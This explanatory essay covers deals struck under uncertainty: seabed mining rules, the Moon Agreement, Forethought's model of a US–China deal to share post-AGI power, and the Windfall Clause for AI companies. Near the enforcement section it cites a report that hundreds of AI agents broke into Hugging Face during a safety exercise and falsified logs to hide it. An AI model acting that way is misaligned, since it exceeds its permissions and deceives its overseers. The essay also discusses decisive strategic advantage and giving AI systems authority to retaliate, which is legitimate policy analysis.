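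Sharing the deep seabed was a popular idea while mining was remote. In 1970 President Richard Nixon proposed a treaty with substantial royalties for developing countries, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the common heritage principle with no votes against. The hard bargaining began in 1973, at a conference on the whole law of the sea that lasted until 1982. Developing countries wanted the new International Seabed Authority to do the mining itself, while industrial countries wanted it only to license their companies.

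In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, backed a compromise in which companies would work alongside the Authority's own mining firm, the Enterprise. A company would have to apply for an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If a company split an area worth $10 billion into parts worth $7 billion and $3 billion, the Authority would reserve the $7 billion part and leave the company with the other. This works only if the Authority can judge which half is worth more, so the company would have to hand over its survey data.

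Negotiators found it easier to divide the mining sites than the wealth from them. The final text also limited how much companies could produce, to protect countries with mines on land. It required companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms and member states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention and four, including the United States, voted against. In July, President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not sign it.

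One of his objections was to the review clause. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would look at how the system was working. If it could not agree within five years, three quarters of the members could adopt changes that would bind all members. The United States could have escaped an unwelcome change only by leaving the whole convention. The Antarctic review had offered a cautious government some protection, but this one would have let other countries write new terms for the country most likely to mine.

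### Who expected to be the miner

Most countries at the conference had a good idea of how they would fare from seabed mining, although the conference is sometimes taken as an example of countries agreeing before they knew who would gain. They did not know how much the mining would be worth in total. By the late 1970s, American companies and partners from a few other rich countries had formed groups to mine the nodules, and in 1978 one group raised hundreds of tonnes of them from the Pacific. Zaire, which exported cobalt, and Chile, which exported copper, could see that seabed metal would compete with theirs.

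Suppose a treaty puts a tenth of all seabed profits into a fund and divides it equally among 150 countries. A country whose companies will do a quarter of the mining pays in $25 million for every $1 billion of profit and gets back less than $1 million. Not knowing how large the profits will be doesn't make the rule attractive to this country, because larger profits only increase its loss. Hirshleifer's farmers could insure each other only because neither knew whose field would do better.

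The likely miners did have a reason to negotiate. A company will more readily spend billions on a mine if other countries recognise its claim to the site, and an international authority could provide that recognition. The negotiators had to settle how much the miners would give in return.

In 1980 Congress hedged by passing the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let American companies mine in international waters while the conference continued. The act also taxed the minerals to raise money for sharing under a future treaty. Perera (2026), in *The Ore Without a Common Court*, points out that the tax had a time limit but the right to apply for a licence did not. The tax was to end after ten years or when a treaty took effect for the United States, whichever came first, and it lapsed in June 1990, before anyone had mined.

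### Rewriting the terms in 1994

By the early 1990s metal prices had fallen and commercial mining seemed a long way off. The convention was about to take effect with hardly any industrialized countries as members, which would have left the Authority with little money and few potential miners. In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that changed the seabed rules.

It removed the production limits, the forced sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would have to start through joint ventures. It also removed the review conference that Reagan had opposed, and it promised the United States a seat on the Council, the Authority's main decision-making body, if the country joined.

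| Agreement | Earliest review | What it takes to change the rules | Has the United States joined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 1991 | Every voting member must ratify | Yes |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | 2048 | All 26 countries that could vote in 1991 must ratify, among others | Yes |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | 15 years after commercial mining starts | Three quarters of the members can bind the rest | No |
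| Seabed rules, 1994 version | Any time the Authority chooses | The Council must agree by consensus | No |

Germany, Japan, France and Britain joined within a few years. President Bill Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it, partly because some senators object to giving an international body power over American companies. The better terms therefore brought in most of the potential miners but not the most powerful, the United States. The countries that could mine got most of what they had asked for. The others kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and a still-undecided share of future profits.

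### Mining without the Authority

The Authority has approved 32 contracts to explore the seabed since 2001, but it still has no rules for mining it. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations on those rules will continue into 2027. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a pause or moratorium until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

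In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 act, changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply to explore and to mine at the same time. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to do both. It had increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 square kilometres to 65,000.

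Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since the order. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where most of the nodules lie, companies had applied for or held American rights over an area about half as large as the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract with the Authority. Some of the American applications overlap with those contract areas, and some overlap with each other.

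The applications cover about 80,000 square kilometres of sites reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Companies gave up these sites under the cut-and-choose rule, which was a fair way to divide an area between two parties who accepted the division but does not bind a third party that never accepted it.

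NOAA holds that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or sailing, which a country may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had warned in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Legal scholars have looked for narrower duties that the United States cannot avoid by staying out of the convention. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage in advance, whoever has the right to the nodules.

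The Authority has more power over The Metals Company because two of the company's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru (now called Naoero) and Tonga, have exploration contracts with the Authority. In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether they were complying with their contracts. The subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal in June 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that the judges ordered the Authority to tell the companies what it suspected them of and let them reply. The orders did not settle whether the companies had broken their contracts.

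Six days later the Council finished a meeting at which it had extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. Several members said the extension would not affect the inquiry. Greenpeace complained that data from the company's work under its contract had already gone into the American applications. The members could not agree whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion about mining by outsiders. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that they settled for compiling their views, without recommendations.

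The American route has its own delays. In September conservation groups sued NOAA for approving the first stage of the company's exploration application without letting the public see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company said in November that it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). A NOAA official was less exact and promised a first mining permit within 12 months (van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). At the start of December, no company had begun commercial mining anywhere.

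The United States never joined the seabed convention, so it has not reneged on it. The sharing rule failed earlier, because it did not attract the country that needed it least. China, Germany, Japan and other members that could develop the technology have stayed in, although none has yet had to share its profits. The Metals Company comes closer to defecting. It used the Authority's system for years, then turned to another government when the rules it was waiting for did not arrive.

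Mining without the Authority's approval still carries risks. Legal 500 warns that companies may face claims under the laws of other countries, and a bank may hesitate to lend against a site that someone else also holds. The Authority's members could deter such mining much more strongly by refusing to process or buy the metal, just as the Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with them. Their willingness to refuse would depend on whether they valued the rule more than the nickel and cobalt.

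### The moon

The Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, also applied the common heritage principle to resources that nobody could reach. It went further than the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves the ownership of extracted minerals unclear. Its members promised to set up a system for sharing the benefits, but only when mining was "about to become feasible". They would then be bargaining when everyone could see which countries had the rockets to get there.

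Fewer than twenty countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. In 1979 nobody could mine the moon or knew what was there to mine, but the two superpowers knew that they were the only countries that had landed anything on it. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own what they extract in space. In 2022 Saudi Arabia, then a member, signed an American-led set of principles for exploring the moon, and its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement took effect in January 2024.

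## A power-sharing deal between the United States and China

When governments adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union were clearly ahead in rocketry. Today it is less clear whether the United States or China will gain more from artificial intelligence. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI might transform the world, sets out the case for a deal between them while this is still uncertain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

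In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems would speed up research, including research on AI, so much that decades of progress would take a few years. One country could come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Forethought suggests that the United States and China agree beforehand to divide future resources in fixed shares, whichever of them would otherwise have won. Of the early deals it considers, it thinks this kind is the most promising and the hardest to bring about.

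### The arithmetic of the deal

Suppose each country now controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will win a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. With a deal, they can divide 10,000 units between them. Let p be the chance that the United States would win, and assume that both governments agree on it.

Forethought measures each government's utility by the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so 1 unit gives a utility of 0, 10 units give 1, 100 give 2 and 10,000 give 4. Every tenfold increase adds the same utility, so a government gains as much utility going from 10 units to 100 as it does going from 1,000 to 10,000.

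Without a deal, the United States has a utility of 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. Its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units, because that amount gives a utility of 4p. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)). Subtracting both amounts from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each government values the gamble at 100 units, so that is the least it would accept in a deal. Satisfying both takes 200 of the 10,000 units available, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. An even split would give each government 5,000 units, fifty times its minimum.

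| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80 per cent | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90 per cent | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95 per cent | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99 per cent | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

As long as neither side is certain to win, some division suits both, but the terms become more lopsided as one side's chance of winning rises. With a 99 per cent chance, the United States would insist on about 91 per cent of everything. Both sides would accept an even split until one side's chance passed about 92.5 per cent. In the bakery example, an even split failed at 58 per cent. The thresholds differ partly because the losing partner there still had $100,000, while the loser here has almost nothing, and partly because the logarithmic utility used here describes a more cautious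 party than the square-root utility used there.

### What waiting costs

Suppose both governments think each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, and know that a breakthrough next year will give one of them a 90 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent, with either equally likely to gain the lead. Either way, the surplus from a deal will then be 6,016, which is 3,784 less than if they agreed today.

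Forethought shows that expected surplus falls whatever the starting odds. A government that expected its estimate of the odds to rise next year would raise it now, so the possible changes in a sensible estimate average out to zero. But a move away from even odds removes more surplus than an equal move towards them adds. If the chance of an American win is 80 per cent and is equally likely to go to 70 or 90, the surplus will go from 8,409 to either 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

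The governments lose less by delaying than the fall in surplus suggests, provided they still reach a deal, because they will have the same 10,000 units to divide. If they wait until the odds have moved from 50 per cent to 90 or 10, and then split the surplus equally, the leader will get 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Before they know which will lead, each values this prospect at 4,587, only 413 less than the 5,000 it could have had at once. The greater danger is that they will fail to agree after the odds have moved, leaving each with only a gamble that it valued at 100 units beforehand.

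Forethought finds that the side that is ahead, rather than the side that is behind, can gain from waiting, because the least it would accept rises faster when its chances improve than it falls when they get worse. The table continues the example of an 80 per cent chance of an American win and assumes that the two sides always share the surplus equally.

| | Deal now, at 80 per cent | Deal later, at 70 per cent | Deal later, at 90 per cent | What waiting is worth today |
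|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,789 | 5,308 | 6,989 | 6,091 |
| China | 4,211 | 4,692 | 3,011 | 3,759 |

The United States would gain about 300 units by waiting, and China would lose about 450. China could therefore offer the United States more now. If China accepted 3,860 units and left the United States 6,140, both would do better than by waiting. Forethought cites the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will find a deal that captures all the available gains. Forethought concludes that both countries should want to sign early, whatever the odds.

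If China is behind, it has to make this offer without knowing how much the United States expects to gain from delay. It may also find the offer humiliating, since it would be giving up territory or influence it does not yet have in return for a promise it cannot enforce.

### When both sides expect to win

The model assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. Suppose instead that each believes its own chance of winning is q. It will accept an even split only if it prefers 5,000 units to a gamble with a chance q of 10,000 units and a chance 1 − q of 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, it will accept if q is at most 0.925. With square-root utility, the limit is about 0.70. If utility is linear, meaning that a government wants as many units as possible on average, the limit is about 0.5.

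The next table shows the surplus that remains when both governments are equally optimistic. "None" means their demands add up to more than 10,000.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 9,800 | 4,900 | None |
| 60 per cent | 9,498 | 2,704 | None |
| 70 per cent | 8,738 | 116 | None |
| 80 per cent | 6,830 | None | None |
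| 90 per cent | 2,038 | None | None |

So two very cautious governments can reach a deal even when both are wildly overconfident, but two moderately cautious ones can't. In the motorcycle experiment, students who learned which side they were on before reading the same file guessed awards that were thousands of dollars apart. Two governments, each reading its own secret intelligence, could easily disagree more.

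There are already signs that American leaders think they are winning. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Donald Trump as saying in November that "We're leading in AI by a lot" and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the United States is "obviously" ahead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a country that leads today may not win, and politicians have reasons to sound more confident than they are.

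When both sides are overconfident, better information can help. Suppose both have square-root utility and each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so they cannot agree. They then test each other's systems and both conclude that the United States has a 70 per cent chance. The least the Americans would accept is now 4,942 units and the least the Chinese would accept is 942, which leaves a surplus of about 4,100. They can now make a deal, even though they have learned who is ahead. Hirshleifer's farmers, who were hurt by news, already agreed about the odds.

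### Are governments cautious about power?

Forethought assumes that both governments are risk-averse about their share of future resources. Whether a government would accept an even split depends partly on how risk-averse it is. If it assigns 0 to being dominated by its rival and 1 to dominating its rival, it will accept an even split when it values the split above its probability of winning. An even split is worth 0.925 with logarithmic utility, about 0.70 with square-root utility and 0.5 with linear utility.

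A government that mainly fears domination would put the number high. In Forethought's example, 5,000 units is 500 times what each country has now, and it is hard to see what a state would need another 5,000 for. But a government may want resources in order to be stronger than its rival, and an equal share would give it only half of what it wants. A government with a mission, such as spreading its political system as widely as possible, might value each extra unit as much as the last. Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, has said that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who sees the contest that way may see little value in an equal split.

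The people who negotiate also have limited terms. An American president with two years left in office may not face the consequences of losing a race that ends in ten years, which could make him either more careless about the risk or less interested in insuring against it.

The surplus of 9,800 also depends heavily on the assumption that losing leaves a country with a single unit, because the logarithm falls steeply as amounts become very small. Suppose instead that the winner would get 9,000 units and the loser 1,000, a hundred times what it has now. At even odds each side then values the gamble at 3,000 units, the surplus falls to 4,000, and a side would reject an even split if it thought its chance of winning was above about 73 per cent. A government that expects to fall behind but keep its independence has less reason to insure itself through a deal than one that expects to be conquered.

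Governments with linear utility, which do not mind risk, can still gain from a deal if racing would destroy some of what they are competing for. Suppose that the race, or a war that it sets off, would destroy 2,000 of the 10,000 units. At even odds, each side values the race at 4,000 units (ignoring the loser's single unit), so the surplus from a deal is 2,000. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it values the race at 7,200 and China values it at 800. The surplus is still 2,000, but the United States would reject an even split because it would get only 5,000.

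These savings, like those from avoiding the farmers' quarrel, do not depend on ignorance about who will win. But they shrink as the race goes on, because no deal can recover money already spent. A promise to share would save money only if both sides stopped racing, and two governments that did not trust each other might sign the agreement and keep racing in case it failed.

Both countries may also be unsure how large the total will be. A deal over that uncertainty requires some difference between them, such as in their attitudes to risk. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units in a rich future and 10 in a poor one, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, and Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in the rich future and she pays him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount Bob would value equally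 to his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

### Keeping the deal once one side leads

Under an even split, the eventual winner would give up 5,000 units. If a failed attempt to break the agreement would leave a government with 1 unit, it would face the same choice as before it signed, between 5,000 units for certain and a gamble for 10,000. The caution that led it to sign would therefore also discourage it from cheating. With logarithmic utility, it would keep the deal until its chance of getting away with cheating passed 92.5 per cent.

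A decisive advantage would put that chance close to 100 per cent. States keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions and a bad reputation, but Forethought accepts that neither would matter to a country about to dominate the rest. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarises the paper, replied that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals, and that it is dangerous to assume they would keep these ones. Baruch and the Soviet delegates had the same difficulty in 1946, when each plan required one side to give up its advantage first.

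Forethought proposes several ways to keep such a deal stable. In the first, both countries grow in proportion, so that neither can win outright, and each retaliates against small violations. Suppose a minor act of cheating would gain the United States 30 units this year, and Chinese retaliation would take 10 units from it in every later year. If the United States values each year's units at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the future losses total 90 units and it does better not to cheat. If it values them at only half the previous year's, the losses total 10 units and it does better to cheat.

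For a deal to last, each side must be able to see what the other is building, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapms met the first condition with satellites and, later, inspections on the ground. A related treaty limited defences against missiles, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain by striking. For AI, Forethought suggests that each country might likewise leave the other a way to disable its systems. Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But a country might secretly acquire what it needs to break away, and if it succeeded, the other could not punish it later. Fearon also found that states that care more about the future hold out longer over the terms, which can delay a deal.

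The second remedy is to settle less at a time. A first agreement might cover only the resources that countries could use within 20 years and commit both sides to renegotiate before it ends. This limits the damage if the terms turn out badly, as the review clause did in Antarctica. But if one side is stronger when they renegotiate, it will get better terms. Forethought also warns that the countries might race for the strongest position as the first agreement neared its end, and that it could then collapse too.

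Each government could bind itself to the deal by giving AI systems the authority to retaliate against violations, even if its leaders would later prefer not to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. Forethought imagines a much less crude system that would impose a small penalty for a small violation. A government could also install systems that would damage its own country if it broke the deal.

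The other side would need to check that these systems did what their owners claimed, which may be as hard as checking for secret weapons. It would also be unwise to give today's AI that much authority. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

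The two countries could also build an enforcer together, such as a jointly controlled army run by AI and strong enough to deter either of them. In the past, nobody could safely create such a force, because whoever captured it would have gained total power. Forethought thinks an AI-run force might avoid this, because both sides would design its motives and could in principle make them easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. But the builders would have to work out how to do this before the intelligence explosion got far, when their tools for checking an AI's motives would be least developed.

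The last proposal is for the United States and China to combine some functions they now carry out separately, so that each comes to depend on the other. The countries of the European Union gave up separate trade policies and, in many cases, separate currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI jointly. A single AI system with goals that both governments accepted would go further, since it could enforce the agreement that created it. The two governments could instead agree not to build such powerful systems until people knew how to control them. That would postpone the contest without settling how to divide the gains, and each country would still have to trust that the other was not building one in secret.

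Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. It says the remedies can reinforce each other, though officials may find the most promising ones too strange to adopt. It also notes that a deal can be worth signing even if it might not hold. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning without a deal, but a government that kept its word would have only a 20 per cent chance if the other side cheated. With logarithmic utility, the government should sign if it thinks the deal has at least a 41 per cent chance of holding. With square-root utility, it needs about 60 per cent.

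### Deciding before anyone is wise enough

The remedies would make an early deal harder to escape, which is a drawback if the deal is foolish. Many people who study advanced AI think governments should put off lasting decisions until they understand the new world better and have had time to reflect. Forethought agrees that this is the main argument against early deals.

A party that regrets a deal only because it turned out to be the winner has no good complaint, any more than a homeowner whose house never burned down can complain about having bought insurance. But people may reason badly when they sign. Society does not let children marry or take on debt, because they may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought also cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling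 with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

Governments have more advisers than the Russian voucher holders had, but they can also misjudge what something will be worth. In 1967 Pardo wrongly expected the seabed to earn billions by 1975. Negotiators dividing the gains from AI would have to guess which resources will matter, and might rely on advice from AI systems they do not fully trust or understand. They would also be making commitments for people not yet born, who may want quite different things.

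Forethought's safeguards are mainly for private deals, such as one person selling another a claim on future wealth. People would have to show that they understood a deal before making it. Nobody could commit more than, say, 10 per cent of what they would eventually own. Judges could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them, and the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether to void their contract.

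A cap would also work well for states. Instead of agreeing to an even split, the United States and China could agree only that the winner will give the loser a fixed part of its 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility and even odds, a small gift would provide most of the expected benefit of an even split.

| Part the winner gives up | Winner has | Loser has | Value to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
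| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 per cent | 9,900 | 101 | 1,000 |
| 10 per cent | 9,000 | 1,001 | 3,001 |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,000 |

A promise that the winner will give the loser 10 per cent of the resources gives both sides well over half the value of an even split, and if they turn out to have misjudged what the resources are worth, the winner has given up only a tenth. The winner is also less tempted to break a promise to hand over 1,000 units than one to hand over 5,000. But it would have to hand them over after it had won, when nobody could force it to. Proportional growth would avoid this problem for as long as it lasted, because neither country would win.

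Rules for voiding an agreement would work much less well between governments. The country that found itself ahead would have a strong reason to claim that the original terms were a mistake, and there is no court above it to tell an honest mistake from regret. If an AI model decided such claims, the two governments would also have to bargain over which model to use.

Forethought argues that outsiders might also welcome a deal. If one country won everything, a single ruler could impose narrow values and nobody could leave. If both systems survived, people could compare them, and each side could trade things it cared less about for things it cared more about. Someone unsure which values are right would have reason to prefer a deal to staking the whole future on one set.

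This defence is weaker for countries left out of the negotiations. Forethought's general case for early deals is that they benefit everyone who signs and hurt nobody else, but a treaty in which two governments divide the future leaves the other 190 or so with whatever the two allow them. Including them would be fairer but slower, because, as Forethought notes, every additional party can hold out for better terms.

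### What the two governments have agreed

The diplomacy so far concerns accidents and safety. On 24 September 2026, while the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted Trump as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." The same day, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

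A day later, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue. In the official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another session by November and have a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

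The channel is for emergencies in which one country might mistake an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered this. The governments still have to define an incident and decide who will answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need laws or rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side.

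A hotline benefits both countries whoever is ahead, as the ban on bombs in orbit did. The leader gives up none of its lead, so both governments could accept a hotline even if they knew who would win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. In Forethought's model, that confidence would make him less willing to accept an equal division. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

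On 16 November the American government tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres in other countries. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as saying that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions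 about using nuclear weapons in human hands.

According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor the new understanding or which operations count as major. If the two governments took the understanding seriously, it would rule out one of Forethought's remedies, an AI system with authority to retaliate against a cheating rival regardless of what its own country's leaders wanted. Such a system is close to what Bessent said the governments had rejected.

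Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead the AI race. It reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Trump had said in an interview that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

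The chip controls work against a power-sharing deal. Balanced growth would require the United States either to let China buy the chips it needs to keep pace or to slow its own companies, but Bessent told an interviewer, "We must stay ahead." The Americans may be right that they can keep their lead. But if they behaved like the cautious governments in Forethought's model, they would still offer China a share with an 80 per cent chance of winning, though a smaller one. Neither country has proposed any share. Most likely, their leaders don't expect a winner to take everything, or do expect one and like their chances, or see no way to enforce a division.

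A lasting deal would also have to survive changes of leadership. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. The Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority.

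According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, while China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip controls. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at a summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their tariff truce expires.

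## The Windfall Clause for AI companies

AI companies could also promise to share their gains before anyone has won, and they wouldn't need a treaty to do it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that each company sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed about 1 per cent of gross world product in a year. Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year.

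### What a company would owe

*The Windfall Clause* suggests, as an illustration only, a schedule that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further bracket of profit.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | Share of all its profit a company owes at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
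| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 to 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 47 per cent |

Each rate applies only to its own slice, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The 1 per cent rate starts well below a windfall so that companies get used to paying while the sums are small. Early payments would also make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

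*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (all figures are in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total, $488 billion, is about a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, it would give each about $49 a year.

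### A promise that gets more expensive

O'Keefe and colleagues also estimate what it would have cost a company to sign in 2019. They assume it had a 1 per cent chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. Because a payment due in forty years costs much less than one due today, they discount at 10 per cent a year. This gives an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest cash donation by any company in 2015. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion.

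Suppose the company waits, and its chance of earning the $5 trillion a year from 2060 improves. The next table uses the usual method.

| Year of signing | Chance of the windfall | Expected cost of signing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 per cent | $1.1 billion |
| 2050 | 10 per cent | $207 billion |
| 2055 | 50 per cent | $1.7 trillion |
| 2060 | Certain | $5.4 trillion |

In every row the promise costs about a tenth of the profit the company can expect, but the benefits of signing do not grow in proportion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill from customers, recruit more easily because many AI researchers want a responsible employer, and face less risk of hostile regulation or seizure. These benefits might be worth a billion dollars in 2019, but it is hard to believe they would be worth $1.7 trillion in 2055. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call the clause a "time-sensitive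 project".

Companies that expect to lose can sign at any time because they expect to pay little, but for the same reason their promises are unlikely to raise much money. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company's willingness to sign should be treated as evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. Ben had the same reason to be wary when Anna was eager to fix a price for the bakery. One variation in the paper would let a company with better prospects promise a smaller share, much as an unequal split can keep a likely winner interested in a deal.

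### Who gets the insurance

Hirshleifer's farmers gave up corn after a good harvest and received corn after a bad one. A company that signs the Windfall Clause gives up money if it wins but receives nothing if it loses, because the money goes to humanity at large. The companies insure the public, including people who lose their jobs to AI, and receive only goodwill and some political protection in return.

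The companies could instead insure one another. Suppose two of them each have an even chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the loser gets nothing, and their owners have the same square-root attitude to risk as the bakery partners.

| Where the winner's $488 billion goes | Winner keeps | Loser receives | Value to each company beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | $5,000 billion | $0 | $1,250 billion |
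| To the public | $4,512 billion | $0 | $1,128 billion |
| To the losing company | $4,512 billion | $488 billion | $1,992 billion |

A payment from the winner makes both companies worse off if it goes to the public, but much better off if it goes to the loser. Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers if the bank fails, but nothing protects a company's shareholders if a rival takes the whole market.

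Companies have not written such a pact, partly because competition law would probably forbid it. Companies that share profits have less reason to compete. Many shareholders can also insure themselves by buying shares in both companies, so the pact would mainly help founders and employees whose wealth depends on one of them. It would also leave out the people the Windfall Clause was written for.

### How sharing could make a race safer

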